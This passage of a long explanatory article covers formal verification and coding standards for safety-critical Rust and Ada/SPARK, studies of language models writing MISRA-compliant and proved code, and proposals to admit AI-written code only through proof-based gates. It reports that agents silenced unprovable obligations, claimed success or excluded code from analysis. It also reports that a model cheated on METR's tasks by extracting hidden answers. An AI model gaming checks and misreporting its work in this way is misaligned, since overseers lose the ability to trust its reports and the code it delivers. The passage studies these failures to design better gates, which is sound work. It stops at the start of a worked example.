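Several tools try to prove properties that the Rust compiler doesn't check. Kani explores all inputs to a test program, usually with a limit on how many times each loop runs, and looks for panics, overflows and some errors in unsafe code. Creusot and Verus rely on contracts and loop invariants that the programmer writes, as GNATprove does. Creusot also uses the same verification system as GNATprove, Why3. With Creusot or Verus, a programmer could prove that the corrected `average` function returns the right result.

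GNATprove reads the same contracts as the Ada compiler, which is an advantage over Rust's proof tools. Those come from separate projects, and each has its own notation and supports its own subset of the language. Werner and Wübbeke list as an open question whether Kani and Creusot can handle industrial programs. They also ask whether formal verification would be enough to get unsafe code accepted at ASIL D.

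### Does Rust reduce faults in practice?

The best field evidence comes from Google's Android. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), written by a Google employee, reports that they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, and that Rust code had a thousand times fewer of them per line than Android's C and C++ code.

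Google has promoted its move to Rust, so it has an interest in these results. The comparison isn't controlled either, because the Rust code is newer and different people may have written it for different purposes. The ratio of 1,000 is imprecise because it is based on very few known faults in the Rust code, one of which was a near miss that Google caught before release. But such biases are unlikely to account for all of a difference this large, and the compiler is designed to prevent exactly this kind of fault.

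Google reports benefits beyond security. Its engineers undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them, though these figures could partly reflect the kinds of changes that teams chose to write in Rust. Kroah-Hartman estimated at a Rust conference that the language would eliminate about 60% of Linux kernel bugs, mostly unchecked errors and mistakes with locks.

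Phones aren't safety-certified systems. Google's vulnerability figures leave out many faults that matter in a car or an aircraft, because a panic, a missed deadline or a wrong result may not be a security vulnerability. Android can often restart a program that stops, but a brake controller may not have time to. No comparable study seems to exist for Rust in certified products, and Werner and Wübbeke call for one that compares Rust's defects per thousand lines with those of C and C++.

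### Is Rust ready for certified systems?

Teams already ship Rust in products at SIL 2 and ASIL B, according to the Rust Project's *Safety-Critical Rust*. LeVasseur's interviews include an engineer working on mobile robots certified to SIL 2. Another interviewee's company supplies software that analyses brain activity in intensive care units, which falls in the middle of the medical software standard's three classes. Neither company is named, so outsiders can't look up their certificates.

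Safety assessors also need documents and tools that the language itself doesn't supply:

- **A language specification.** Rust has no ISO standard. The company Ferrous Systems started a specification for certification purposes, and the Rust Project took it over in 2025. The project aims to update it within six weeks of each new stable version of Rust.
- **Coding guidelines.** The engineering body SAE issued its recommendations in March 2026. SAE International's *Safety and Cybersecurity Recommendations for the Use of the Rust Language* (2026) explains how Rust can support a safety argument under ISO 26262 or DO-178C. The Consortium's own guidelines still cover only some of the planned rules, and it hopes to write most of the rest by the end of 2026.
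- **Test coverage.** Rust's standard compiler can't measure MC/DC, the test coverage that aviation's strictest level requires. LeVasseur says that developers removed an early version because nobody had committed to maintaining it. The Rust Project made restoring it a goal for 2026.

A project also needs a qualified compiler, one with enough evidence for an assessor to trust it. The best known is Ferrocene, from Ferrous Systems. Ferrous Systems (2025) says that the certification company TÜV SÜD qualified the compiler for ASIL D and SIL 3. In *Ferrocene 24.08.0 now available!* (2024), Ferrous Systems claimed SIL 4, but it now says only that it supports customers' efforts to reach that level. For aviation, it supports work up to DAL C, two levels below the strictest. ETN reports that a second supplier, HighTec, has a Rust compiler qualified for ASIL D.

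A compiler qualified for ASIL D doesn't make the programs it builds suitable for ASIL D. Every Rust program contains parts of the core library, which provides basic types and operations. Williams (2026) reports in *Ferrocene 26.02.0 adds automotive core certification* that TÜV SÜD has certified a subset of Ferrocene's version, but only to SIL 2 and, since early 2026, ASIL B. A team working at ASIL D would have to produce further evidence for the library code it uses. LeVasseur's interviewees also found code from other projects hard to justify at higher levels, and often rewrote it.

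Some recently announced products are still to come. In December 2025 Ferrous Systems named two customers, a maker of ultrasonic sensors for robots and a developer of collision protection for mines, as "on track" to deploy certified products. For railways, Universal Signalling (2026) announced on 29 September that it would work with the Ferrocene team on the first Rust certification package under EN 50716. Universal Signalling writes most of its products in Rust, and its chief technology officer says Rust can't be deployed on railways without such certification.

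## Can language models write code that passes these checks?

Language models can write code that passes a MISRA checker or GNATprove, though often not at the first attempt. Most tests since 2025 have used small programs. The largest, published in July 2026, produced about 76,000 lines of Ada with no unproved checks in GNATprove, but some of that code was still wrong.

### Do chatbots follow MISRA's rules when asked?

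Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that implements "popular Checksum algorithms". (A checksum is a short number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption.) The prompt said the code should be "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. Umer checked the answers with PC-lint Plus against the 2008 rules, which MISRA had replaced in 2023. None of the programs complied:

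| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. A program that compiles could still calculate the wrong checksum, so the last column doesn't show which programs worked.

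The violation counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the code is. Two lines of test code produced 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations, and one of those lines, which lists eight sample bytes, produced 12. Another violation came from the expression `(sum2 << 8U) | sum1`. The rule requires a conversion to 16 bits straight after the shift, but ChatGPT's code converted the whole expression instead, which gives the same answer.

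When Umer pointed out individual violations, every chatbot could correct them. Only ChatGPT consistently found and fixed all violations of the chosen rules throughout a program.

### Does the compliant code work?

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) tested newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Google (Gemini 3 Pro), all released by December 2025, along with Claude and two versions of Copilot. Öztop, a master's student, calls the Claude model "5.5 Sonnet", which matches no model available at the time, so it is unclear which version the results describe.

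The first task was to write CRC16, a common checksum. The second was to write an encoder for COBS, a method that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark its end. Each model tried each task three times, which gave 36 files. Öztop ran every program on one test input and used PC-lint Plus to count violations of MISRA C:2012 outside the test code.

| Assistant | Violations per CRC16 file | Violations per COBS file | COBS files that passed at first |
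|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

All the CRC16 files passed on the first attempt except two of GitHub Copilot's. On COBS, Claude had the fewest violations and the most failures. Öztop suggests that Claude put the coding standard ahead of the algorithm, but three files are too few to show this. Claude's two failed encoders added extra zeros to the output, possibly as end markers, which the prompt mentions but doesn't ask the encoder to add. DeepSeek's one failure was in its test code, so the encoder may have been correct.

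The passes are also weak evidence that the code is correct, because the test message was only 12 bytes long. COBS has a special case for runs of 254 bytes without a zero, and an encoder that got that case wrong would still have passed.

Just over half of the COBS violations, 68 of 132, broke the advisory rule that a function should have a single exit. Rozenau notes that this rule became optional in the 2025 edition, so a checker set to the current rules could report about half as many violations for the same files. Three violations were more serious because they broke the rule against moving a pointer outside its array. All three were in decoders, which Öztop hadn't asked for and only ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot wrote.

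Öztop concludes that all six assistants failed to comply fully, but the CRC16 results are better than that conclusion suggests. Gemini's three CRC16 files had one violation in total, so at least two had none, and all three passed the test. Öztop doesn't report how many of the 36 files were both correct and free of violations, which someone choosing an acceptance gate would need to know.

### How much do better prompts help?

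The preprint *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a larger experiment, with 26 C++ tasks, four models and 20 runs under each condition. The models included GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers first counted violations of MISRA C++:2023 in the models' ordinary output, then gave each model short instructions about the three, five or ten rules it broke most often.

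Without the instructions, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. The instructions reduced this by 44% to 83%, depending on the model, so the figure in the title is the best result. With the instructions, GPT-5 and o3 produced about four violations per thousand lines. Violations of rules not included in the instructions also fell.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with safety. The rule broken most often at the start was an advisory one that discourages standard integer type names such as `int`. A model can comply by using different names, without changing what the program does.

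The researchers also tested whether the programs worked. The share that passed these tests fell significantly in two of the 12 combinations of model and instructions: GPT-4.1 with three rules and o3 with ten. In both cases, a customer who saw only the MISRA report would have thought the code had improved.

The starting rate in this experiment was far lower than in Umer's, where the five programs had 155 violations in 314 lines, or nearly 500 per thousand lines. The two studies used different models, tasks and editions of the rules, so the difference doesn't measure progress between models.

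### What is MISRA's position on AI-generated code?

MISRA has long had separate guidance for automatic code generation, which MISRA (2025) defines as translating a model of a control system, usually a diagram, into equivalent source code. It compares this process to compilation. Engineers can run the diagram as a simulation, give the simulation and the generated code the same inputs, and compare the results. Language models generate code from English prompts, which can't be run, so engineers can't check their output this way.

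MISRA relaxes some of its rules for code translated from diagrams. One of these rules forbids names that differ only by easily confused characters, such as the letter O and the digit 0. Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce told eeNews Europe that such rules don't apply to generated code that no human reads or modifies.

According to Rozenau, MISRA holds code from a language model to the same standards as human-written code because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of a code generator. Rozenau adds that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for such code. Rozenau is paraphrasing MISRA and works for Parasoft, which sells tools for static analysis and unit testing, but the distinction between language models and code generators fits MISRA's definition of generated code. It also makes sense, because programmers will usually have to read and maintain what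 a language model writes.

### Can a model supply the annotations for a proof?

SPARK requires more from a model than MISRA C does, because GNATprove often needs loop invariants and other annotations as well as correct code. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, tested separately whether a model could supply the annotations. They took 16 programs that GNATprove had already proved and removed annotations in five ways to make 71 test cases. Their tool, Marmaragan, prompted GPT-4o to restore whatever annotations the proof needed without changing what the program did. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

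| What the researchers removed | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| One assertion | 7 of 7 |
| The last invariant of one loop | 14 of 22 |
| The last invariant of every loop | 6 of 12 |
| All annotations in the program body | 5 of 14 |
| All annotations in one loop that had at least two invariants | 4 of 16 |

The 50.7% success rate in the paper's abstract is 36 out of 71 cases. It counts a case as solved if the model succeeded under any of five settings, each allowing 12 attempts. A user of the tool would choose one setting, and the best two each solved 24 cases, or about a third. When Cramer and McIntyre repeated those two settings, the totals were 25 and 26.

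Some of the original programs may have been in GPT-4o's training data. To test for this, Cramer and McIntyre included five programs published after the model's training ended. It solved 16 of the 36 cases based on those five and 20 of the other 35, so it wasn't just recalling answers, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

GNATprove would reject a false loop invariant but accept an unproved assumption. Marmaragan's prompt asked for annotations such as invariants and assertions but did not forbid assumptions, so the success rate is reliable only if no solution used one.

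### Why can't the SPARK scores be compared?

In 2026, members of an Ada forum posted two informal tests of newer models. Set beside Marmaragan's result, they seem to show rapid progress:

| Test | Model | What the model received | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmaragan | GPT-4o | Finished code without some of its annotations | 36 of 71 |
| Test by Steelman's developer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 SPARK programming tasks | 9 of 19 |
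| New SPARK track | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Formal specifications and written guidance | 25 of 26 |

Each test used different tasks and different amounts of help, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. The last score comes from a model small enough to run on a desktop computer, and it doesn't show that this model is better at SPARK than Claude.

The Claude result comes from the forum thread *Steelman*, named after a small model trained to write Ada. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced, wrote 16 programs that compiled. Of these, 12 passed their tests and GNATprove proved nine, so at least three passed the tests without a complete proof. GNATprove proved three of Steelman's programs.

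The developer had earlier tested Claude and a previous version of *Steelman* on 923 prompts, scoring only whether the code compiled. Steelman scored 68.6% and Claude 40.3%. On the SPARK tasks, Claude did better on compilation, tests and proof. The developer then acknowledged never having run GNATprove on Steelman's output before, and planned to add proof to the model's training. Both sets of results come from the developer of a competing model, but that developer had no reason to exaggerate Claude's lead on the SPARK tasks.

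The 25 out of 26 result comes from a SPARK version of an existing benchmark. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code that a prover would accept. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, a language designed for proof, 44% in Rust with the proof tool Verus, and 27% in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In the forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, an Ada programmer describes translating 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK.

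In the programmer's first run, the model had five attempts at each of 26 tasks and saw GNATprove's messages after each failure, but it solved none. It failed every task because of the same mistake, a missing array initialisation, even though it wrote a sound loop invariant for 22 of them. The programmer then gave the model a short explanation of how to write such code. Using the same explanation for every task and only one attempt at each, the model solved 19. It solved 25 after further rounds of revising the explanation instead of the code.

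The poster reports that four of the last six solutions depended on guidance written for earlier work, which weakens that figure. It also reports that four of the tasks closely resembled ones the guidance had already covered. Without those four tasks, the scores are 15 and 21 out of 22. Even so, a few paragraphs of advice raised the score from 0 to 19 with no change to the model. A low score may therefore mean only that the model didn't know one SPARK convention.

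### How does the new track guard against empty proofs?

GNATprove reports no failures both when it has proved everything and when it had nothing to check. The track therefore fails any submission for which GNATprove produced no checks. Its author added this safeguard after once mistaking the second case for the first.

The track also includes deliberately bad submissions to test its checks, which must reject all of them. These submissions contain wrong code, unproved assumptions, code excluded from analysis or syntax errors. The 26 reference solutions test whether the tasks can be passed, and GNATprove proved all 387 of their proof obligations.

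The same author later reported faulty tasks in *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*. Four had contradictory postconditions, so no correct program could meet them. In another, the proof failed because of code that the model couldn't edit. It is hard to see how these could be among the 26 tasks with proved reference solutions, and the post doesn't explain this. The author now advises reading the score of 25 with these defects in mind.

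One task, computing the running product of a list of numbers, shows why comparing languages is difficult. Eight of nine leading models solved it in Dafny, but none did in Lean or Verus. The post attributes this to the translation. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while the translated tasks used fixed-size integers, so the models also had to prove that the product never overflowed. Multiplying seven factors of 1,000 overflows a 64-bit integer.

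To find out whether the failures came from the models or the task, the author gave three models the correct loop invariant for the SPARK version. All three wrote the right algorithm and bound, but GNATprove still couldn't complete the proof, so counting these results as model failures would be misleading.

### What happened with a real C++ program?

Benchmark tasks usually come with a specification written for the purpose. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a more realistic job from April 2026. Tony Aiello, who manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, asked an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run tools by itself) to translate part of a US Air Force research system for coordinating drones from C++ into SPARK. Aiello doesn't name the model.

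The agent first wrote requirements and tests for the existing C++ code. It then wrote about a thousand lines of SPARK and corrected them until they gave the same results as the C++. Aiello found the code readable and sensibly written.

The agent then tried to prove that the program had no run-time errors, and failed almost completely. It filled the code with annotations that justified the unproved checks instead of resolving them. Aiello spent about two weeks, on and off, working with the agent to get much of the code proved.

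Some obstacles came from how the agent had written the program. The main procedure had more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops, so Aiello had the agent divide it into smaller subprograms. The agent had also copied the general-purpose number types from the C++ code, so GNATprove had to allow for any value of those types, including sensor angles and altitudes that could never occur. Narrower types that excluded these values made the proof possible.

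Other checks failed because the program was wrong. The C++ code could calculate an almost infinite or even negative width for the area a sensor covered, and the agent had copied this fault into SPARK. The failed proofs led Aiello to the fault, which tests comparing the two versions couldn't reveal because both gave the same wrong answer.

AdaCore says the agent completed the proof by itself after Aiello drafted a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent reads before it starts. The draft was based on lessons from this program, so it may help less on others. The proof also relied on an unproved statement about the sine function, because SPARK's definition was too imprecise. AdaCore has an interest in showing that AI and SPARK work well together, which makes its frank account of the first attempt more credible.

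### How much did agents prove in the largest experiment?

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a much larger success. Philipp works for secunet, a German security company that also employs Cramer. The project used two agents in turn, the first running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the second Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote cryptographic software and programs for secure communication in Ada and SPARK from published standards or descriptions in English.

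The agent wrote tests, contracts and code, ran GNATprove, and used the failures to decide what to change. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for these modules. The agent had a skill file with instructions for diagnosing failed proofs, and after each project it updated the file with what had worked.

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in 77,700 lines of code. A person wrote 1,800 of those lines, a hash map (a table for looking up values by key) with 5,039 obligations. The agents wrote the remaining lines, about 75,900, with 44,241 obligations.

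What the proofs establish varies a great deal between modules:

| Module | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test data |
| Ed25519 signatures | Absence of run-time errors | Official test data |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS, designed to resist quantum computers | Absence of run-time errors | Official test data |
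| LMS/HSS signatures, also designed to resist quantum computers | Absence of run-time errors, and that a new key's first signature verifies | Official test data |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the code that reads incoming data, absence of run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 with a Matrix chat client, and SSH | Absence of run-time errors | Connections to independent software |
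| Hash map, written by a person | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

The agents achieved functional correctness mainly where the mathematics was simple enough to write down as a model. For example, GNATprove proved that the X25519 code performs the intended calculation in the right number system. None of the communication protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps messages secret. Philipp describes the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs as prototypes.

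The number of obligations doesn't indicate how much a proof establishes. The cryptographic library has about 1,050 per thousand lines and the certificate authority about 160, yet both mix functional proofs with proofs that rule out only run-time errors.

The automatic provers could not prove two mathematical facts, one in ML-KEM and one in AES, so the agent wrote proofs of them for Isabelle. Isabelle checks each step of a proof, but someone has to supply the steps. These two are better evidence of a model's ability to write proofs than the total count, since automatic provers proved nearly all of the rest.

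### Which faults survived the proofs?

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits of a message into each number. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. The mistake can't cause an overflow or a bad array index, so GNATprove proved the code free of run-time errors. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the fault.

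The second fault was in SSH, which encrypts remote connections. Each side calculates its encryption keys by joining four values and hashing the result. The agent swapped two of the values:

```text
Standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
Agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

Both versions hash the same values, so the swap caused no run-time check to fail, and no contract specified the order. The agent's program could still connect to OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, because that stage doesn't use the new keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent's program had been tested against a copy of itself, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

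Which faults a check exposes depends on where its definition of correct behaviour comes from. AdaCore's tests were based on the faulty C++, so they missed faults in the drone software that proof exposed. In Philipp's collection, the agent had written the contracts used in the proofs, and tests exposed faults that the proofs didn't cover. The tests that caught the FrodoKEM and SSH faults used official data and someone else's software.

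The 1,600 tests that Philipp ran have this limit too. The agent wrote many of them, and nobody audited those separately, so a test may share a wrong assumption with the code. Philipp relies on connections to outside programs as the safeguard.

GNATprove can't detect every weakness that matters in cryptography either. If a calculation takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker may be able to work out the key from the timing. Philipp tested several modules for this with two timing tools and made the agent correct any failure, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the code is free of timing leaks.

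### Did the agents try to avoid the checks?

On its first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it silenced them and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and added a rule against it to the skill file. The agent then excluded code from the analysis in many places instead.

Philipp didn't ban exclusions automatically, because some code, such as network connection handling, has a good reason to be outside SPARK. The rule therefore depends on the skill file and human reviewers. AdaCore's agent similarly bypassed proof by justifying checks it couldn't prove, and Philipp cites similar behaviour in AlphaVerus, a project that generates proved Rust code. None of these accounts includes how often this happened, but in two SPARK projects with different supervisors, an agent bypassed proof soon after its proofs began to fail.

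### Was it really 20 to 40 times cheaper?

Philipp writes in the abstract that supervising the agents took about 20 to 40 times less time than proving comparable software by hand would. This range comes from a single comparison with a junior SPARK developer, who had taken about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable FrodoKEM program and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agent's version for about six hours, which gives a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on building the skill file doubles the hours and lowers the ratio to 20.

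Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks. Philipp already knew SPARK well, and a less experienced supervisor might have needed longer or missed the silenced obligations. Neither program had a proof of functional correctness, so the ratio doesn't apply to the hash functions or AES.

The code may also be hard to maintain. The agent copied FrodoKEM's logic for each size instead of writing one general version, so maintainers will have to make every correction several times. Some of its comments didn't match the code.

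ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp then produced the remaining protocols and quantum-resistant modules with what the paper calls comparable effort, some of them in a single run with little supervision. Even a small fraction of the claimed saving would be large by the standards of earlier SPARK projects.

Philipp has published the code, the proofs and the skill files, so other people can rerun GNATprove and search for exclusions, but they can't verify the hours. Philipp saw no change in quality after switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, but the two models worked on different parts of the collection, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since July 2026, and no comparable SPARK results for them seem to be available yet.

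## What does this experience predict for confining AI-generated code?

Some AI safety researchers want to make the acceptance gate a general rule, so that computers run AI-written code only if an independent checker accepts it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its version on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. AI would write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People would stay in charge of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. Eventually, powerful chips would run only programs that have a valid proof.

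The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker only 300 lines long. If the checker is correct, it will reject an invalid proof however clever or hostile its author is.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that nothing else can guarantee control of a very capable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful AI might find it. This argument only concerns whether a proof exists, and a proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so a gate that requires one will reject some safe programs.

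In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from programs to everything an AI system does. Besides a specification and a verifier, they require a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They argue that testing can't give the same assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

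Later reports support the research but make weaker claims for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists proofs about AI-written code as a priority, but says current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects coding agents to make formal verification cheaper and more widely usable, though not to remove every risk.

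Critics object mainly to the world model. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model people or living cells precisely enough to prove what will happen to them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a widely used testing library says that even with a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality.

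Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least:

```text
(1 - ε)^n
```

For 10,000 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, this is only 37%. To reach 99%, ε must be about one in a million, and someone has to justify that number.

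These objections are weaker against a gate for ordinary code, where the specification may only need to describe inputs and outputs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified tools. Even this narrower proposal depends on five premises: checking the code does not require trusting its author, the subset can express the needed programs, the checked properties include those that matter, the code cannot bypass the checks, and people will accept the added effort and expense.

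### Can the checker ignore who wrote the code?

This premise holds for sound proofs but not for clean MISRA C reports. The quality of the checker matters more with an AI author, because an agent can try again after every rejection.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each proof, and a proof was accepted only if it passed the kernel of the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step. Iris's developers had already proved these lemmas, so the model may have seen their proofs in training. This weakens the result as evidence of the model's ability, but the agent's proofs are still valid.

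GNATprove has no such kernel to recheck its results. Its users have to trust the translation into WhyML, the ownership check and whichever prover reports success. A programmer who notices a bug in one of these will probably report it, but an agent that keeps any code that passes could rely on the bug unnoticed, even with no intent to deceive. Kobeissi's attacks on Hax showed that a comparable tool has such weaknesses.

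The proof must also be about the program itself. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, proves properties of a specification and relies on AI to turn it into code. Its author acknowledges that nothing proves the code follows the specification. Run-time assertions check whether it does, but only on the paths that run.

### Can the subset express the programs people want?

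In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, in reply to the objection that the halting problem prevents any tool from verifying software in general. SPARK's history supports him for conventional programs. The restrictions do burden programmers. SPARK had no pointers for about thirty years, and Ravenscar programmers still find timeouts awkward. AI should reduce this burden, since an agent can easily restructure code to fit the rules.

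Neural networks are a much bigger obstacle. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can carry a proof, without making it perform worse. Nobody seems to have done this for a large language model. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that conventional software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

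A verified program can also call an unverified model while it runs. For example, a short loop could query a language model for the next action and carry out whatever it returns. GNATprove might prove the loop free of run-time errors, but the proof wouldn't limit which actions the model could return. The specification would have to restrict what the loop may carry out, for instance by listing the files that the program may change.

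### Do the checked properties include the ones that matter?

Code can be free of run-time errors and still do harm, because run-time checks only enforce the rules of the language. A program can fully open a valve that it should close without breaking any of those rules, since no calculation overflows and "fully open" is a valid setting. To rule this out, someone has to specify when the valve must be closed.

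Lutz (1993) found that serious errors often begin with such requirements. The study traced the causes of safety-related software errors in two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. A later summary with the same title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), lists 87 errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Faults in how parts of the system interacted came mostly from poor communication between teams. The other faults arose mainly because developers hadn't recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the errors of this kind, a requirement was missing.

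A proof can't show that a program breaks a requirement nobody wrote down. If the requirement was written down but the programmer misread it, a correct contract can expose the mistake, and Lutz recommended formal specification partly for this reason. Lutz's study covers only errors that lasted until integration and system testing, so it doesn't show what share of all programming errors come from requirements.

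Requirements also change after launch. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of critical problems on seven spacecraft in flight. On one spacecraft, a damaged solar array couldn't deploy correctly, so engineers added a software function to compensate. Eighteen of the reports, about 10%, revealed a new requirement. A specification therefore can't stay fixed for the life of a system, although most of these problems had other causes.

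The essay's example of the Perseverance Mars lander shows how much of a mission's risk can lie outside the software. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out faults in the lander's program, but this did not rule out broken hardware or a bad landing. The essay says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

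Harm to other systems is especially hard to specify. A commenter on the essay points out that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But no one could write a specification that forbids every sequence of normal requests that might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. *Re:Form* (2025) notes that even proved code may behave unexpectedly on inputs the specification doesn't cover.

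Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions differ, so that a person can choose between them. They also warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Weak contracts are therefore riskier when an AI writes the code. A human programmer is unlikely to exploit the weak contract for `Average` by always returning `A`, but an agent that optimises for a completed proof might.

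Using an existing program as the specification avoids some of this work but preserves the old program's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that when AI translates code from C to Rust, it should prove that the two programs are equivalent. In AdaCore's drone project, a proof of equivalence would have required the SPARK version to calculate negative sensor widths, as the C++ did.

### Can every escape hatch be closed?

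Like human programmers, AI agents have silenced checks they couldn't pass. Philipp concludes that an agent will "weaken the question rather than strengthen the code" if that is the easier way to pass.

Kan and colleagues enforce their rules outside the agent. Their system blocks any edit that adds an unproved axiom or the command that makes Coq accept a theorem without proof. After each round, it checks that the agent hasn't removed or altered a lemma it was supposed to prove. The agent can't run its own builds, because leftover files could disrupt later checks. For SPARK, where some code has to stay outside the subset, people could approve a list of excluded units in advance and have an automated check reject any other exclusions.

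If a gate misses some evasions, its pass rate can be very misleading. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating it detected:

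| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The results show that anyone who publishes a gate's pass rate should explain how they looked for evasions and counted them. They don't measure how often this model would evade GNATprove, because the tasks didn't involve proof.

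METR also warns that if later models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a gate operator who finds fewer silenced checks each month would not know whether the models were silencing fewer checks or hiding them better.

### Will people bear the cost?

The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says verified software is rare because of the expert effort it takes. The companies that paid for it often had a customer or standard that demanded it. AI greatly reduces one part of the effort, because an agent can write thousands of annotations and keep retrying a proof without getting tired.

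People still have to write the specifications and judge the exceptions. If about 1% of checks needed a justification, as in AdaCore's sample report, the agents' part of Philipp's collection would have needed about 400, and someone should read each one. If AI produces ten times as much code, there will be ten times as many exceptions to review unless the rate falls, and reviewers get tired. Proof also takes computer time. Philipp reports that a full run of GNATprove on the collection takes hours.

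AI also makes unverified code faster to produce, so a company in a hurry can still save time by skipping the proof. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro would legally require chipmakers to build hardware that won't run unproved code, under standards like those for approving new drugs. The US military's Ada mandate was short-lived, which is a discouraging precedent for such a law.

### A worked gate

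Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to write part of the software for a pump that gives patients a painkiller on request. Doctors require that no patient receive more than a set limit in any 60 minutes. The hospital's engineers write this specification:

```ada
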